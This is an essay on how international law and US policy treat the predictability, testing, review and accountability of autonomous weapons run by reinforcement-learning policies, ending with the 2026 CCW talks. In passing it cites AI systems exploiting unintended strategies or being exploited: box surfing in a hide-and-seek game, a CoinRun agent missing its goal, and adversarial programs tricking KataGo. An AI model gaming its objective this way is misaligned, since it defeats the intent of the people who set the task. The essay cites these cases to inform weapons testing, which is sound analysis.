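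Suppose a drone attacks the right target in 990 of 1,000 realistic trials. In the other ten it attacks something else, and engineers cannot find a common cause.

Supporters of existing law can argue that the drone is not indiscriminate by nature, because a commander can direct it at a military objective and it usually attacks the right one. Artillery also misses, but its shells scatter around the aim point. If nearly all of them land within 200 metres of that point, the gunner can choose a target 500 metres from the nearest house. The drone could make a mistake anywhere in its search area, so distance from the intended target gives civilians no comparable protection.

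At sea, the boundary of the area can provide that protection. If the area is empty and run-time assurance keeps the drone inside it, even an inexplicable mistake is unlikely to harm civilians. In the town, the commander cannot tell whether the morning's light or traffic will make the drone fail. Under existing law, it is therefore fairly clear that the drone may be lawful at sea but not in the town.

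The answer under the ICRC's definition depends on what "sufficiently" means. If people must be able to explain each failure, a treaty would ban the drone even for use at sea. If they only need to understand enough to limit the effects of a particular use, the launch at sea could be lawful.

The second reading fits better with the ICRC's argument about limiting effects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for treaty talks, supports a draft ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. The draft treats explainability as a separate requirement, so the drone might fall outside the ban but still fail that requirement.

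There is still a case for the stricter reading. An enemy might discover what makes the drone fail before its own side does, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. Supporters of existing law also have to explain who would be responsible if everyone acted reasonably and the drone killed civilians anyway.

### What reviewers can learn from a frozen policy

A state should discover many of these problems before a commander receives the weapon. When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state decides how to conduct this weapons review. Only a handful of states are known to conduct such reviews, including the United States, which is not a party to the protocol.

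Reviewers traditionally examine the weapon itself, for example to find out whether a bullet causes unnecessary suffering, and leave targeting to commanders. If a learned policy selects the targets, reviewers also have to examine whether people can follow the targeting rules when using it. It is unclear how well the policy must perform. An international tribunal has required human attackers to have a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers want machines to perform at least as well as a trained operator, and better where possible.

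If the policy is frozen, test results can apply to every copy, provided the hardware and the rest of the software also stay the same. Reviewers can replay recorded scenes, test the run-time limits separately and attach conditions to their approval, such as "only against warships, for no more than an hour, outside shipping lanes". They cannot use good average test results to approve the drone for places unlike those in the tests.

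They also have to look beyond the part that recognises targets. Kwik and Van Engers point out that navigation and positioning can affect how well a weapon selects targets, and that both functions may use the same perception software. For example, a policy that always approaches from a low angle might show the recognition network too little of a vehicle for it to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

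According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. This includes a software update that changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. The size of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes the weapon's behaviour, because two training runs with almost identical settings can produce very different policies. Reviewers can start by repeating the old tests, but they should compare individual results as well as totals, because the old and new policies might each fail ten of 1,000 trials but fail different ones.

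### When a weapon keeps learning after approval

Learning in the field could make a weapon's approval out of date, even if no engineer modifies the weapon. Many lawyers therefore propose repeated reviews during service. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a drone could learn a new behaviour and use it before the next review.

Repeated reviews can satisfy Article 36 if each one covers the drone's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Designers would therefore have to restrict what it can learn, perhaps by letting it adjust its flight path but not its target profile. If its learning were less predictable, designers would have to tighten these restrictions or reviewers would have to examine the drone more often.

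One proposal would require another review when a weapon learns a new behaviour, but not when it improves an approved one. A drone could learn to aim ahead of a moving vehicle without another review, provided the change did not increase the risk of unlawful harm. It would need one if it learned to attack closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed.

This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to RL. An unforeseen behaviour can also improve performance on the same task, as box surfing did for the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. A drone exploring in combat might also try attacks that it had estimated to be worse than others.

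If 200 drones learn separately, reviewers may have to examine 200 policies. At two working days each, one round of reviews would take 400 working days. Automated checks could help, but someone would still have to decide which changes are legally important.

An armed force could instead collect data from all the drones, train one new policy at a base and install it as a frozen update. This would let reviewers examine the new behaviour before anyone used it, but it would be slower than learning in the field. The delay could be a serious disadvantage against an enemy that changes its camouflage or jamming every few days.

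### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike?

GIGA, a German research institute, says that the commander who authorises a weapon's deployment is accountable under international humanitarian law, but that holding one commander accountable does not cover the responsibility of everyone involved. Programmers may be unable to predict how a weapon will learn, commanders may not understand how it works internally, and manufacturers may know little about where armed forces will use it.

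Criminal law usually depends on what a person intended or knew. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an attacker to direct the attack against them intentionally. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted to include recklessness. Three commanders who send the drone over the town could therefore be in very different positions:

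- The first knows that only refugees are using the lorries and launches the drone to kill them. This is an intentional attack on civilians.
- The second ignores a warning that the drone sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers in rain. This may be reckless, but a conviction under the Rome Statute would be harder to obtain.
- The third follows every condition of a careful approval, and the drone kills civilians because of an unknown fault. This is probably not a crime.

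Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not make a commander guilty of whatever the drone does. The rule could apply if a subordinate committed a crime with the drone and the commander failed to act.

A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A state may therefore be responsible for some deaths for which no individual is guilty, but only if the strike violated the law. The state could argue that it took every feasible precaution and that the drone malfunctioned. To challenge that account, victims would need test records, the review and the drone's logs, which reveal much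 more than wreckage like that from the Zaporizhzhia strike. The state would hold most of those records.

Developers are further from the decision to attack. A developer who deliberately trained a drone to kill civilians could be guilty of assisting a war crime. But the Rome Statute generally requires a person who assists to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so it would rarely cover an engineer who was careless in writing the reward function.

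Victims might sue the developer instead, although military contractors often have special protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from certain claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A court would have to decide whether a reward function is a precise enough specification for behaviour that neither the government nor the contractor foresaw. The warning requirement gives developers a reason to disclose the failures they find, but not necessarily to look for more.

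## What rules have governments set for predictability and human control?

International law requires many states to review new weapons, but it lets each state decide how much testing is enough and how closely people must supervise a weapon in use. The Pentagon has had a policy on both, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

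The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, either one by one or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target is not a specific group, so a drone that searches for any lorry of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model. The drones near Bakhmut would also count as autonomous if, as reported, people selected only the area.

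### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander could exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the duration and the kind of target. A Pentagon official said in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The official was describing the department's practice, which the directive would allow it to change.

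Other requirements are easier to test:

- The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off.
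- The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The main exceptions are for defence. For example, a weapon that protects a manned base from a missile barrage does not need this approval if it attacks only equipment and an operator can intervene. A Patriot battery that intercepts missiles automatically would probably qualify for this exception, although a Patriot in automatic mode killed an American pilot in 2003.

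The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate rules on testing and the law of war still apply. But the waiver removes one of the main checks on testing, because officials also use the senior review to verify that the testing was good enough.

The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability standards. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

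### Testing a learned policy, then retraining it

Suppose the Pentagon wants to approve the lorry-hunting drone, which runs a frozen RL policy, and later retrains the policy to handle new camouflage. The table applies four of the directive's requirements to the original and retrained versions.

| Requirement | The frozen policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the intended area and time, or stop | Run-time assurance can enforce this whatever the policy has learned | Earlier tests of the safety mechanism still apply if the aircraft and sensors are the same |
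| Work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy | Testers can train opponents to find weaknesses, but a good result covers only the opponents they tried | Testers have to search again, because the weaknesses may have changed |
| Let staff audit and explain the technology | Developers can supply the reward, simulator and training records, but may be unable to explain a particular choice | Developers have to document the new training run |
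| Let operators understand the weapon's limits | Operators can study where it failed in trials | What operators learned about the old policy may mislead them |

After a software change, testers must also look for new "operating states" and test each one. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. This suits software that engineers have written as a set of modes, such as search, track, attack and return, because testers know to examine any mode that is added. But retraining could change which lorries the drone attacks without changing the list of modes, so testers who looked only for new modes would miss the change. To find it, they would have to run the old and new policies through the same scenarios and compare what each one did.

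It is also unclear whether the retrained drone would need another senior review. The directive requires one if a weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved version, so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining can change every parameter in a network without changing its structure or the training program, so a developer could argue that the algorithm is the same. But the parameters determine what the drone does, so comparing behaviour would be a better guide than comparing code to whether the old approval still applies.

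The directive also requires engineers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast correction is valuable, but it leaves less time for testing. If a team can run 100 independent trials a week and installs a retrained policy every week, a week without failures rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 trials, or 30 weeks, and the team would have replaced the policy 29 times by then. A simulator could run the trials sooner, but the results would depend on how well it matched the battlefield.

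The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests, and it has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in service. Read literally, it would require new tests after every flight if a policy updated itself during each one.

### An order to rewrite it in 90 days

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors were fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect troops and make attacks more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians.

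Delay can be harmful because a base without a working defence against drones remains in danger while officials review one, and because a policy soon becomes useless against new jamming if engineers cannot update it. The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed similarly argues that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". However, NSPM-11 does not identify which parts of Directive 3000.09 are unnecessary, so it gives little help in judging whether a faster process would lose anything important.

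The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention predictability. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A landmine could meet that definition, even though its effects are unpredictable. Robustness is more demanding because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. The CoinRun agent would not meet the robustness requirement, because it ran past the coin after researchers moved it.

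The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify whether people must be able to act before a strike, so an armed force that could only ground its drones after a mistaken attack might claim to meet this definition. The memorandum also aims to prevent suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a more useful safeguard for predictability, because it would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a policy that the Pentagon had tested.

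Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also argued that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, so that an ally would restrict American access to its bases or airspace. One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by weapons.

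Nobody outside the Pentagon had seen a revision, so Gallego was objecting to what one might contain. But his concern about manipulation has some experimental support. The programs that beat KataGo could consult a copy of it but did not tamper with it. They won by making moves that led it to make mistakes.

The deadline passed on 3 September. Later that month the new directive was still unpublished, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, a Korean summary of a Washington Post report. News coverage up to 4 December did not indicate that it had been published. The Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it, just as it approved the targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. Under that doctrine, people would move from initiating actions to monitoring actions that AI initiates, a role closer to vetoing actions than to approving them.

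### Other changes to testing and approval

Hegseth has already shortened some approvals for weapons that defend against drones. A memorandum he signed on 28 September stops the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews and allows interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

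Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense for an unchanged weapon, but when an agent's policy is retrained, officials would have to decide whether the change had created new risk before running the tests that might reveal it. They could instead treat any change to the policy's parameters as material until a standard set of tests shows otherwise.

On 30 September, Hegseth also set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its staff will try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, so the people responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly would also test them. The armed services already test their own weapons under Directive 3000.09,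 with oversight from a separate Pentagon testing office, so the effect would depend on whether that office kept its role. This may become clearer soon, because the project's leaders plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the Geneva report left out

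Governments have discussed shared rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for 2026 tasked a group of government experts with formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

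From November 2024, the chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts circulated successive versions of a "rolling text", which are listed by date in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, early on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

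The Washington Post, as summarised by Segye Ilbo, reported that a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation disappeared during about 15 hours of editing by American and Russian diplomats. The Post's three unnamed sources said that the United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

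The table combines these two accounts with a third, from a South Korean campaigner who attended the session and described it in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final report | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Included | Removed | Human Rights Watch, Segye Ilbo |
| Explainability and traceability | Included | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
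| Human review of targets that AI selects | Required before an attack | Removed | Segye Ilbo |
| Design and development of weapons | Included | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Order of words | "human judgment and control" | "control and human judgment" | OhmyNews |

It therefore seems likely that the words on predictability were removed, but the accounts vary in strength from point to point. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and the Post's sources were anonymous. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report from the last scheduled day of the talks, provides some independent support. It cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late deletions. None of these accounts establishes which of the two countries wanted this deletion. Only a comparison of the chair's last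 draft with the adopted report would show whether the deleted words had created a duty or merely described good practice.

The change in word order mattered to several delegations. Egypt's delegate argued that control means little without judgement, and that putting "control" first might let a state claim it had complied by fitting a technical safeguard to the machine. A drone with run-time assurance could illustrate the problem, since it would stay within its boundary even if nobody had considered who lived there. Ireland and Norway partly addressed this concern by securing a sentence in the final report that requires people, however they exercise control, to judge which measures are necessary to comply with humanitarian law and to carry them out.

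Deleting "predictable" removes an explicit requirement that a weapons reviewer could have turned into tests. It does not make unpredictable attacks lawful, because a commander must still foresee a weapon's effects to obey existing law. For weapons trained by RL, deleting "design and development" may matter as much, because developers choose the reward, the simulator and the range of training conditions long before a commander receives the weapon.

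The deleted words resemble language in American policy. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to function as anticipated and includes "traceable" and "reliable" among its principles for AI. The Post also noted the similarity. American diplomats may therefore have objected less to the standards than to accepting them in an international text that could lead to a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

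The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be complete by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the conference, describes how the proposal weakened:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
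2. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

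The parties adopted the last version on 21 November. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one. Any party can still block a binding protocol at the end of the two years.

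Reports differ on which countries are obstructing binding rules for autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents, while nearly 100 states want to adopt such rules quickly. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary. Both accounts could be true if the United States opposed committing to binding rules but would accept talks with no predetermined outcome, whereas Russia objected even to the word "negotiate".

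### Would a treaty make weapons more predictable?

The United States holds that humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war and that guidelines would be more suitable than a new treaty. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this view. Russia's reasons for rejecting particular words in November are less clear, and its mission did not comment to Reuters. Løvold heard that Russia's chief delegate claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

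Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for decisions made by people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said machines cannot assess context as people can and nobody can hold an object accountable, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Campaigners add that delay favours the weapons' makers. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official urges states to start negotiating before armed forces depend on these systems.

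The two sides differ partly on who decides how predictable a weapon must be. Under existing law each state largely decides for itself, and national policies use flexible terms. France, for example, bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP that this control varies with the system and the situation (Rabechault and Zamora, *'A moral red line'?*). The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as flexible. Two states could therefore test the same drone, get the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its own rules.

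A treaty that only required weapons to be "predictable" would leave much of this freedom in place. Inspectors could more easily check compliance with limits on operating time and area, like those the Red Cross recommends, or with a requirement to repeat specified tests whenever developers retrain a policy. States could also adopt these measures as guidelines, as the United States prefers, but other states would then have no legal claim against a government that ignored them.

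Neither approach would necessarily cover AI that only recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the Geneva agenda was "very narrow" because it left out most battlefield uses of AI, particularly generating targets. A rule about weapons that act without an operator would not apply to the imaginary clinic strike, because an officer approved it. The human review reportedly dropped from the September text might have helped if the reviewer had time to check the original evidence.

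Governments that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. No single state could veto a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join. American forces rely on bases and overflight rights in other countries, according to Gallego's letter. If some of those countries joined, the treaty might still affect American forces indirectly.
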